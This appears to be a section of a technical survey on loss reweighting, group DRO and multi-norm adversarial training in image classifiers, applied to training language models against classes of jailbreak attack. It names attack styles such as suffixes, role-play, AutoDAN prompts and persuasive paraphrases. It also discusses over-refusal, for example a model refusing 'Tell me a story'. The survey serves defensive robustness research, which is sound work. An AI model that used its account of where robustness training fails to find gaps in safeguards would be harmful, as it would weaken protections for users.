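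The weights can take a long time to lose their effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks at least as fast as $1/\log t$ over $t$ steps, and that the weights change only the constant in this bound. The bound at 1,000 steps halves only after 1,000,000 steps. They also find that the weights change the solution on data that a linear model cannot separate.

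Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, saw the same fading in neural networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using class weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports similar results from a small replication.

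### Group DRO with and without strong regularization

Group DRO changes its weights during training, but this doesn't help if every group's training loss can reach zero. Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually, but not always, goes with the correct label:

- 4,795 pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The smallest group has 56 waterbirds on land.
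- 162,770 photographs of celebrities with blond or dark hair. The smallest group has 1,387 blond men.
- 206,175 sentence pairs, where the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually go with contradiction. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs where the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

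They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image classifier, on the pictures and BERT, an early language model, on the sentences. The table gives the percentage test accuracy in the worst group. The strong penalty is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the parameters' squared length to the loss. It was 10,000 times the usual size for birds and 1,000 times for faces.

| Training | Birds: average loss | Birds: group DRO | Faces: average loss | Faces: group DRO | Sentences: average loss | Sentences: group DRO |
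|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | no benefit | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group, and group DRO had almost no advantage on faces or sentences. But on birds, group DRO led by 17 points even though both models fitted all the training data. The limit argument is therefore only approximate for real networks trained for a finite time.

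Strong regularization helped group DRO but hurt average-loss training, because a model that can't fit all its training data must fit some of it poorly. With the strong penalty on the bird dataset, average-loss training reached only 36% training accuracy in the worst group, while group DRO reached 98%. Early-stopped group DRO lowered average test accuracy by one to three points.

### The whole family of reweighting methods

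Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the argument to any method that minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change at every step. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is average-loss training.) These methods include fixed class weights, group DRO and CVaR. For linear models with squared loss and linearly independent inputs, they prove that every such method reaches the same solution if its training error goes to zero. The proof is the same as in the example above. The parameters can only move along the training inputs, and only one combination of those inputs fits every target.

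The result extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, provided that each example's weight settles at some positive value. As the layers get wider, the difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and one trained without reweighting shrinks towards zero.

A little regularization doesn't restore the effect of the weights. If the regularized network still gets its training error below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from the ordinary network's by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. In a test with six images of handwritten digits, average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters. They still did with a penalty of 0.1, but with a penalty of 10 the three solutions differed and none fitted the data perfectly.

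Zhai and colleagues assume that the network is linear or extremely wide and that training continues for long enough, and they acknowledge that both assumptions are strong. In defence of the second, they say that early stopping has helped on some easy tasks but not reliably in real applications. In their account, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting parameters. For a developer with a fixed budget, this favours spending on new examples over reweighting old ones, at least once the model fits all its training examples.

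### Ways to make weights count

Early stopping and strong regularization both keep the model from fitting all its training data. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) gives a mathematical account, for squared loss, of why weights have an effect early in training. But the effect of a weight then also depends on when training stops or how strong the regularization is. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the penalty so that a weight of two counts twice as much, but they offer no rule. They also found that an L2 penalty partly restored the effect of the weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't.

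#### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. They blame the exponential tail of the logistic loss, because it makes a weight equivalent to a fixed shift in the margin. Their replacement loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha}$ for large margins $m$. With $\alpha = 1$, an example with weight 8 and margin 80 has the same loss as one with weight 1 and margin 10. A weight now corresponds to a ratio between margins, so its effect doesn't shrink as the margins grow.

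But the weights have to be surprisingly large. Suppose the inputs are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so that each example's margin depends mainly on its own coefficient in $\theta$. For a fixed length of $\theta$, minimizing $\sum_i w_i/m_i$ makes each margin $m_i$ proportional to the cube root of the example's weight $w_i$. If one class has a tenth as many examples as the other, each of its examples needs a coefficient ten times as large to balance the two classes, which requires a weight of 1,000 instead of 10.

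Wang and colleagues prove that in a setting like this, test error with cubed weights goes to zero as the data grow, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at 12.5% or more if the imbalance is large enough. They also trained networks on images of cats and dogs in a ratio of ten to one, and on a small set of celebrity faces, continuing after training accuracy reached 100%. Weights had little effect with the usual loss but gave statistically significant gains with the new one. Raising the weights to a power increased the gains, though they used exponents of only 1.5 and 2, the largest that kept training stable.

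This remedy would be hard to apply directly to jailbreak training, because a language model's loss covers a sequence of tokens and has several terms. CAPO's loss already differs in penalizing the squared distance from a finite target, so CAPO is better compared with the least-squares example, where weights also stop mattering once the model reaches every target.

#### Balancing the groups by discarding data

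Subsampling removes examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. Unlike weighting, it changes which examples the model has to fit, so it can move the final decision boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling one class clearly changed their networks' predictions, and that weighting did not correct for this.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on the same three tasks and a fourth, detecting toxic online comments. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, with five runs of each. The table shows the percent accuracy in the worst group.

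| Method | Birds | Faces | Sentences | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Drawing groups equally often | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO leads only because of the sentence pairs. Without them, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words affect only a small part of that data, so full balancing loses more there than it gains.

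When the comparison included only runs with weak regularization and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for equal drawing and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. A pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO. Early-stopped reweighting may succeed partly because it also subsamples the majority group. The best equal-drawing model for faces stopped after about three passes, when it had seen only 44% of the majority group's examples.

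*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a maximum-margin classifier when extreme examples are fairly common. A larger group then contains more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller group.

Subsampling is expensive for a developer who has paid for every example, because it discards many of them. Balancing the sentence data this way keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. With 50 examples of one attack class and 2,000 of another, it would discard 1,950 of the larger class. Subsampling makes more sense as a test on data the developer already has. If it helps, the developer should next buy more examples of the small class.

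#### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training often learns the right features but combines them badly. They trained bird classifiers on data in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when a grey background replaced the scenery. Even for a model trained without any mismatched backgrounds, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

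The method trains the network on all the data with the average loss, then discards its last layer and fits a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The small set must be held out from the first stage, because reusing the training data worked considerably less well. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on birds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on faces, from 65.9% to 74.7% on sentences and from 55.6% to 70.1% on comments. These figures are close to published results for group DRO or slightly better, except on sentences, where group DRO reached 77.7%.

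Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group, but the retrained model still relied on misleading features. Retraining the last layer also can't supply a feature that the network never learned. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies example weights in last-layer retraining. There can be more examples than parameters at this stage, in which case the model can't fit every example and the weights matter again.

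A language model's last layer scores every possible token, so retraining it would affect every answer the model gives. A closer equivalent might be a short final stage that trains a small number of parameters on equal numbers of held-out attacks from each class. The image results make this worth testing, but they don't show that it would stop jailbreaks.

### How far the argument reaches language models

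Language-model fine-tuning often stops long before weights lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, models with extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, compared with the usual three or four passes of fine-tuning. The sentence results above are consistent with this: group DRO had its largest advantage over average-loss training after only a few passes.

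Updating only a few parameters may not prevent a model from fitting every training example. Many developers leave the original model fixed and train low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices added to its existing ones. A rank-8 adapter for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters, far more than one per example in a set of 6,000 jailbreaks. Whether the model fits them all depends on the loss function and the length of training, so the training loss for each class is a better guide than the number of parameters.

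Generating new attacks during training changes the problem more fundamentally, because the proofs assume a fixed set of examples. R2D2 keeps revising its prompts and CAT computes new perturbations at every step, so a class's loss stays above zero, and its weight can keep affecting training, as long as the attacker can find an attack that works. But if the model learns to resist every allowed perturbation of every training request, all the losses approach their minimum and the weights stop mattering again, even though attacks on new requests may still succeed. The loss cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues added have a similar effect, because even a large weight changes little once a loss term is nearly switched off.

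Attack classes also conflict with each other differently from the groups in the image datasets. Those groups need different labels, and a misleading background pulls the model towards the wrong one. Attack classes all need the same response, a safe answer, so they compete mainly through the model's limited capacity and the utility term. The nearest equivalent to a misleading background is the blunt phrasing that made one model refuse "Tell me a story". A developer who weights only attack classes can't correct that problem, because it affects harmless requests, which need their own groups and weights.

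Direct evidence from larger language models is mixed. *STaR-DRO* (2026) compared standard group DRO with ordinary fine-tuning on a labelling task with main codes and sub-codes. Group DRO improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on both kinds of code for a 70-billion-parameter model. For three smaller Llama models, it lowered F1 by an average of 1.91 points on main codes and 1.64 on sub-codes. The paper attributes the losses to noisy weight updates from small batches and to weight spread over groups that didn't need it.

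This failure differs from the one in the proofs because the weights had an effect, though often a harmful one. It also conflicts with earlier work, cited in *Thumb on the Scale*, in which weights affected larger models less than smaller ones. In jailbreak training, Zhang and colleagues found that WARDEN helped most where the original method had left the model vulnerable, and that moderate reweighting gave the best balance of robustness and usefulness.

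A developer can check which situation applies by comparing training and held-out results for each class. If a class still has a high training loss, more weight may lower it. If the training loss is near its minimum but held-out attacks from that class still succeed, the model has fitted the training examples without learning to resist the class, and more weight on those examples is unlikely to help.

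### How weights can do harm

#### Mislabelled examples

The rules that give more weight to hard examples also give more weight to mislabelled ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training examples are mislabelled and have a loss of 5.0 each, while the rest have a loss of 0.5 each.

| Rule | Share of weight on the mislabelled examples |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2% |
| Exponential weights, $\lambda = 5$ | 5% |
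| CVaR, worst 10% | 20% |
| Exponential weights, $\lambda = 1$ | 65% |
| CVaR, worst 2% | 100% |

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) measured the damage on a dataset of 5,049 defendants, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. They compared average-loss training with DRO based on CVaR and on the chi-square divergence. Both kinds of DRO had lower and much less stable accuracy, even in the worst group. They then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO performed well and stayed stable. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, average-loss training got only slightly worse, while both kinds of DRO got much worse.

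#### Small classes

Extra weight on a small class can make the model memorize its examples. In the strongly regularized group DRO model for birds, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. The training loss therefore makes a small class look safer than it is. Idrissi and colleagues found that some of their models reached 100% training accuracy in the worst group but scored lower on test data.

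Fixed weights can also overcorrect. Sagawa and colleagues sampled all groups of sentence pairs equally often, so each example in the smallest group appeared about 23 times as often as it would in average-loss training. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for average-loss training and 77.7% for group DRO. They attribute this to too much emphasis on the rare group, to the detriment of the others. Group DRO can avoid the problem by shifting weight away from a group once its loss has fallen.

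#### Errors by the judge

Many developers train on the attacks that an automatic judge counts as successful. If the judge mistakes a refusal for a harmful answer and the developer uses that refusal as $\hat{y}$, the away term lowers the probability of a refusal while the toward term raises it. The loss therefore stays high, the example looks hard, and a rule that weights by loss keeps favouring it.

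Judge errors do similar damage if the developer updates class weights using measured attack success. For example, the model may now resist two classes completely, while the judge wrongly flags 2% of answers in one and 10% in the other. If the classes start with equal weights and the developer multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta p_k}$ after every round of testing, where $p_k$ is the class's measured success rate and $\eta = 1$, the second class has about 98% of the weight after 50 rounds, although no attack in either class has succeeded.

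The label-flipping experiment in *DORO* is only indirect evidence about judge errors, because random flips affect all groups alike, while a judge's error rate differs between attack classes. Averaging over a class removes much of the random error but no consistent error, so class weights may be less sensitive to random errors while consistent errors still affect them fully.

### Remedies and their costs

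#### Discarding the highest losses

The method in *DORO* sorts the losses in each batch, ignores the highest fraction $\varepsilon$ and applies DRO to the rest. On celebrity faces, it raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%, while average-loss training reached 53.9%. On online comments, CVaR alone reached 63.9%, slightly below average-loss training at 64.6%, and discarding the highest losses raised it to 68.0%. Accuracy also varied less during training, though worst-group accuracy still varied about twice as much as with average-loss training.

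The filter can also discard valid but hard examples, because they have high losses too. In the earlier data set of 2,000 jailbreaks, the 100 AutoDAN prompts had the highest loss, so setting $\varepsilon$ to 5% would discard the examples that needed the most attention. On faces, the best setting was 0.5%, and larger values eventually lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating a simple average.

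In a dataset of a few thousand jailbreaks, a person can review the highest-loss examples before discarding any. The top 1% of 6,000 examples is only 60 prompts, and correcting their labels keeps the difficult attacks in the dataset.

#### Comparing with a reference model

Oren and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the unavoidable loss from each topic's loss. A developer can apply the same idea to single examples by subtracting a reference model's loss on each one. Suppose a mislabelled example has a loss of 5.0 under the current model and 4.8 under the reference model, while a difficult but correctly labelled attack has losses of 3.0 and 1.0. Weighting by raw loss would give the mislabelled example more weight, but weighting by the difference would give the attack more, because its difference is 2.0 and the mislabelled example's is 0.2.

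This works only if the reference model hasn't memorized the error. If it has, its loss on the mislabelled example might be 0.1, and the difference would be 4.9. The developer should therefore compute each reference loss with a model trained without that example, for instance by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model with each part left out. This adds several training runs. The correction also hides any attack on which the reference model's loss is as high as the current model's, such as a completely new kind of attack.

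#### Capping the weights

CVaR limits the damage any one example can do by capping its weight at $1/\alpha$ times the ordinary weight. To bound every group's loss, however, $\alpha$ can be no larger than the smallest group's share of the data. In the face data, that share was about 0.8%, which would allow weights up to 125 times the ordinary weight. In the *DORO* experiments that also discarded the highest losses, the best $\alpha$ was 25%, which allows weights only up to four times the ordinary weight.

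At that setting, a class with 0.8% of the examples can have at most 3.2% of the total weight. The cap makes training more stable but limits how much weighting can make up for a shortage of examples. A developer who wants such a class to count for a quarter of the loss has to collect more examples of it or exempt it from the cap.

#### Adjusting for group size

Since small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test results, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding an allowance for that gap:

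$$\min_\theta\max_k\Big\{L_k(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_k}}\Big\}.$$

With $C = 2$, a group of 56 examples gets an allowance of 0.27 and one of 3,498 gets 0.03. Group DRO therefore keeps prioritizing the small group until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the large one's. On birds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On faces, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points. At $C = 4$, the adjustment went too far on birds, improving results for small groups but worsening them for large ones.

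The formula treats all examples as equally informative, but jailbreaks often aren't. Fifty variants of one role-play template probably leave a larger gap than fifty unrelated templates, but both get the same allowance. Counting distinct templates or strategies instead of prompts would be a better rough measure. The adjustment also can't compensate for an attack style that is missing from the training data.

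#### Held-out examples for choosing the settings

Each of these remedies has a setting that the developer needs held-out examples with class labels to choose well. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group test accuracy fell by 17.2 points for equal drawing, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Group labels mattered more for model selection than for training.

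These examples come out of the same budget. Reserving 50 from each of six attack classes would take 300 of 6,000 examples, and an attack success rate near 10% would still have a standard error of about four percentage points in each class. Kirichenko and colleagues reduce this loss of training data by also training on the held-out examples. They use half of them to choose the regularization strength, then fit the last layer on all of them. A developer who does the same needs a separate set of attacks for the final test.

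## Average against maximum training in image classifiers

The bird, face and sentence experiments involved no attacker. Researchers first compared average and maximum training across attack classes in 2019, using image classifiers. In this setting, an attack is a small change to an image, and attack classes differ mainly in how the size of that change is measured.

### The setting and the two rules

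Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to an image's pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Three norms measure its size:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit on it lets an attack change every value slightly.
- The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A limit on it lets an attack change a few values a lot.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, which lies between the other two.

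Each attack class allows any change up to a fixed limit, called its radius. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the usual radii are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 12 for $\ell_1$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Each photograph has 3,072 values, and changing them all by 8/255 gives an $\ell_1$ norm of about 96, well over the $\ell_1$ limit of 12. An $\ell_1$ attack can change 12 values from 0 to 1, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A fourth class rotates the image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels.

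Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined the two training rules that later work compares. Both run every attack on every training image. The average rule trains on all the resulting examples, and the maximum rule trains only on the one with the highest loss. If $L_k(\theta;x)$ is the loss on image $x$ after attack $k$, they minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(\theta;x)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_k L_k(\theta;x)\Big].$$

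The maximum rule picks the worst attack for each image, while group DRO minimizes the largest mean loss of any attack class, $\max_k \mathbb{E}_x[L_k(\theta;x)]$. Suppose one image has losses of 2 and 0 under two attack classes, and another has losses of 0 and 2. Each attack class has a mean loss of 1, so group DRO's objective is 1, but the per-image maximum averages 2. If the loss counts errors, the average per-image maximum is at-least-one success, the fraction of images on which any attack succeeds, and group DRO's objective is worst-class success, the success rate of the most successful attack class.

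Image researchers usually report accuracy under attack instead of attack success. Union accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. It equals one minus the at-least-one success rate, if errors on unaltered images also count as successes for the attacker.

### Why resisting one attack can weaken another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in one simple task, no model can resist both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can shift all the weak features enough to reverse their correlation with the label but can't flip the strong feature, while an $\ell_1$ attack can flip the strong feature but can't shift all the weak ones enough.

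A $+1$ example after the $\ell_\infty$ attack has the same distribution as a $-1$ example after the $\ell_1$ attack. In both, the strong feature points to $+1$ and the faint ones point to $-1$. Any answer that is right for one is therefore wrong for the other. The model's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%, and its average error is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

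A similar proof covers $\ell_\infty$ attacks combined with rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are far more complex than this task, so they also measured the trade-off in trained networks.

### First results

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages of 1,000 test images, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ radius of about 7.8. The last row combines the best result for each attack, and its union figure is what would result if the two attacks succeeded on as many of the same images as possible.

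| Training | $\ell_\infty$ accuracy | $\ell_1$ accuracy | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks only | 71.0 | 16.4 | 43.7 | 16.4 |
| $\ell_1$ attacks only | 53.4 | 66.2 | 59.8 | 53.1 |
| Average rule | 64.1 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| Maximum rule | 65.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| No trade-off | 71.0 | 66.2 | 68.6 | 66.2 |

Both rules did far better on the union than training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, but fell five to seven points short of the best possible result. The maximum rule was ahead on both measures, including the average, which it doesn't target. The lead is small given that each union figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks and rotations, the maximum rule had slightly higher union accuracy (65.7% against 65.2%) and the average rule slightly higher average accuracy (73.0% against 72.4%).

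Both rules also reached 100% training accuracy, which may explain why their results are so close.

The attacks mostly succeeded on the same images. Under the maximum rule, $\ell_1$ attacks, the most successful class, succeeded on 37.5% of images, and at least one attack succeeded on 38.9%, a gap of 1.4 points. In *MixAT*'s test of a language model, the same gap was 12.5 points. The choice between taking the maximum for each request and taking the maximum of the class averages therefore matters more for text.

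The results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were much worse. Separate models reached 91.1% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 78.5% against $\ell_1$ and 71.8% against $\ell_2$. Union accuracy against all three was 52.4% with the maximum rule and 49.9% with the average rule.

Part of the cause was gradient masking, in which a model's loss becomes so flat around an image that a gradient-based search misses attacks that would succeed. Against the gradient search used in training, the maximum-rule model kept 75.7% accuracy for $\ell_2$ changes. Adding other attacks to the evaluation, including one that needs no gradients, lowered this to 56.0%. Masking is especially misleading for the maximum rule because an attack class has a low loss when the search fails for it, and the rule then stops training on that class.

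### Attacks that combine two types

A model that resists each attack separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with attacks that used a share $\beta$ of one class's limit and $1-\beta$ of another's, for example a smaller rotation with weaker noise.

| Attacks | Accuracy when the attacker picks one | Accuracy when the attacker mixes both |
|---|---|---|
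| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |

For a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of noise is no more effective than using the stronger kind alone. If the attacks can lower the classifier's score for the correct label by $D_1$ and $D_2$, a mixture with weights $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ can lower it by $\beta D_1 + (1-\beta) D_2$, which is never more than the larger of the two. Neural networks are close to linear near each image, so mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise adds little. This argument doesn't apply to rotations, which move pixels instead of adding noise. The rate at which at least one of several separate attacks succeeds can therefore be well below the success rate of an attacker who combines them.

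### One attack over all the norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that the average and maximum rules both tend to settle on uneven trade-offs because each attack searches only its own set of changes. The trained model can then resist attacks in some norms well and others badly. On MNIST, they had to stop maximum-rule training after four passes through the data because the model was becoming biased towards $\ell_\infty$ robustness. Only 10% of the settings they tried for that rule gave a union accuracy above 40%.

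Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), uses a single search that can switch between norms:

1. Start with no change to the image and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Make one candidate step for each norm. The $\ell_\infty$ step moves every value by the same amount, the $\ell_2$ step follows the gradient, and the $\ell_1$ step changes only the few values with the largest gradients.
3. Bring each candidate back within its own norm's limit.
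4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

After 50 to 100 rounds, the model trains on the final image. That image always satisfies at least one of the limits, but the search may have passed through the sets defined by several of them.

| Training | MNIST: $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union | CIFAR-10: $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
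| Average rule | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Maximum rule | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| MSD | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD led on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the maximum rule had lower union accuracy than the average rule, even though it targets union accuracy. Maini and colleagues attribute this to training runs that end in poor local minima. They also found that the same MSD model scored 65.2% on MNIST with an attack suite like the one Tramèr and Boneh used, but 58.4% with more attacks and ten random restarts.

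### Results under stronger attacks

Early robustness figures for image classifiers were often too high. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, lowered the reported accuracy of 48 out of 49 defenses, eight of them by more than 30 points. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021), who developed E-AT, compared the rules on CIFAR-10 using one network design and two of AutoAttack's searches.

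| Training | Union | Average | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rule | 40.1 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 40.8 | 84.6 |
| Maximum rule | 44.0 | 53.4 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 45.7 | 80.4 |
| MSD | 43.9 | 53.4 | 49.5 | 65.9 | 44.9 | 81.1 |
| E-AT | 42.4 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 66.4 | 43.0 | 81.9 |

The maximum rule now beat the average rule by 3.9 points on the union, and MSD's lead over it disappeared. The average accuracies were almost equal, but the maximum rule's error rate on unaltered images was 4.2 points higher. Its advantage extended to eight kinds of change that neither rule had trained on, including fog and coloured patches. In that test, which used a larger network, union accuracy was 15.3% for the maximum rule and 10.9% for the average rule.

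E-AT trains on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks but runs only one attack per batch of images. When adapting an existing model, it picks each attack class with a probability proportional to that class's recent error rate. If $\ell_1$ attacks currently cause errors on 60% of images and $\ell_\infty$ attacks on 40%, each batch has a 60% chance of using an $\ell_1$ attack. The class weights therefore depend on attack success instead of training loss. The error rates come from the training batches themselves, so measuring them requires no extra attacks.

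Croce and Hein adapted a model that resisted only $\ell_\infty$ attacks, once with E-AT and once with the maximum rule. Three passes through the data raised the model's union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2% with either method. A pass took 160 seconds with E-AT and 466 seconds with the maximum rule.

### Between the average and the maximum

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, proposed a rule that can behave like either of the other two. It gives the attacks on each image weights $w_k$ that sum to one, and chooses them to maximize

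$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(\theta;x) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_k-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2 .$$

The penalty, whose strength is $\gamma$, pulls the attack weights toward equal values. A very large $\gamma$ gives the average rule, and $\gamma = 0$ gives the maximum rule. Under the maximum rule, the weight can jump from one attack to another and make training unstable. With two attacks whose losses are $L_1$ and $L_2$, the first weight is $\frac{1}{2} + (L_1 - L_2)/2\gamma$, limited to between 0 and 1. For losses of 1.5 and 0.5, the first weight is 0.625 at $\gamma = 4$ and 1 at $\gamma = 1$.

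On MNIST with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the learned weights raised accuracy under the stronger attack only slightly compared with equal weights, from 72.2% to 73.4% for one network and from 84.3% to 84.8% for another. Adding a term that pushes the two attacks to differ in direction helped both methods and reduced the difference between them to 0.15 points or less. The weights can still be useful for diagnosis, since the weight on $\ell_2$ attacks rose as Wang and colleagues enlarged the $\ell_2$ radius.

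*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) keeps the maximum rule but applies it only to the two norms with the largest sets of allowed changes, usually $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. It adds a penalty when the model's predictions differ between the two attacked versions of an image, counting only images that the model classifies correctly under the first attack. The penalty is meant to stop the model from losing one kind of robustness as it gains the other. *RAMP* also mixes in updates from ordinary training, layer by layer, where they point in a similar direction to the adversarial updates.

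When models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy, compared with 44.0% for the maximum rule, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RAMP helped more when adapting a large model to the much larger ImageNet dataset, where it reached 29.1% union accuracy, compared with 23.4% for E-AT. It raised accuracy against $\ell_1$ attacks, where accuracy had been lowest, from 23.8% to 30.0%, and lowered it against $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 38.1% to 35.7%.

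Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept the maximum objective and changed other parts of training. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses several specialized versions of a few network layers and selects one for each input. It still trains on the highest-loss attack for each image, and improves union accuracy over the best earlier method tested by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet-100. *S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, and reports higher union accuracy at two sets of radii.

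*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that larger training sets reduced errors under attacks in all three norms, although accuracy was lower than with a single norm. Labels need checking when comparing papers, because *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average accuracy over two norms, which can be far higher than the share of images classified correctly under both.

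### Applying the results to text

The proof of a trade-off doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks. The proof relies on the fact that attacks on examples with opposite labels can produce the same input. Jailbreaks disguise only harmful requests, and a safe answer is right for all of them, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that resists two attack classes at once. A conflict is more likely between disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The nearest equivalent in the image results is the maximum rule's extra errors on unaltered images, which is a reason to check for over-refusal whenever training emphasizes the worst attack.

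Some of the image methods depend on perturbations with a measurable size. E-AT can leave out $\ell_2$ attacks because a linear classifier that resists the usual $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes must also resist $\ell_2$ changes up to a radius of about 0.62, more than the usual 0.5. When Jiang and Singh raised the $\ell_2$ radius to 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for the maximum rule. A developer can't do a similar calculation to show that training on suffixes and role-play will cover persuasive paraphrases. MSD also has to bring each candidate back within a size limit, which is possible for embedding-space perturbations but not for paraphrases.

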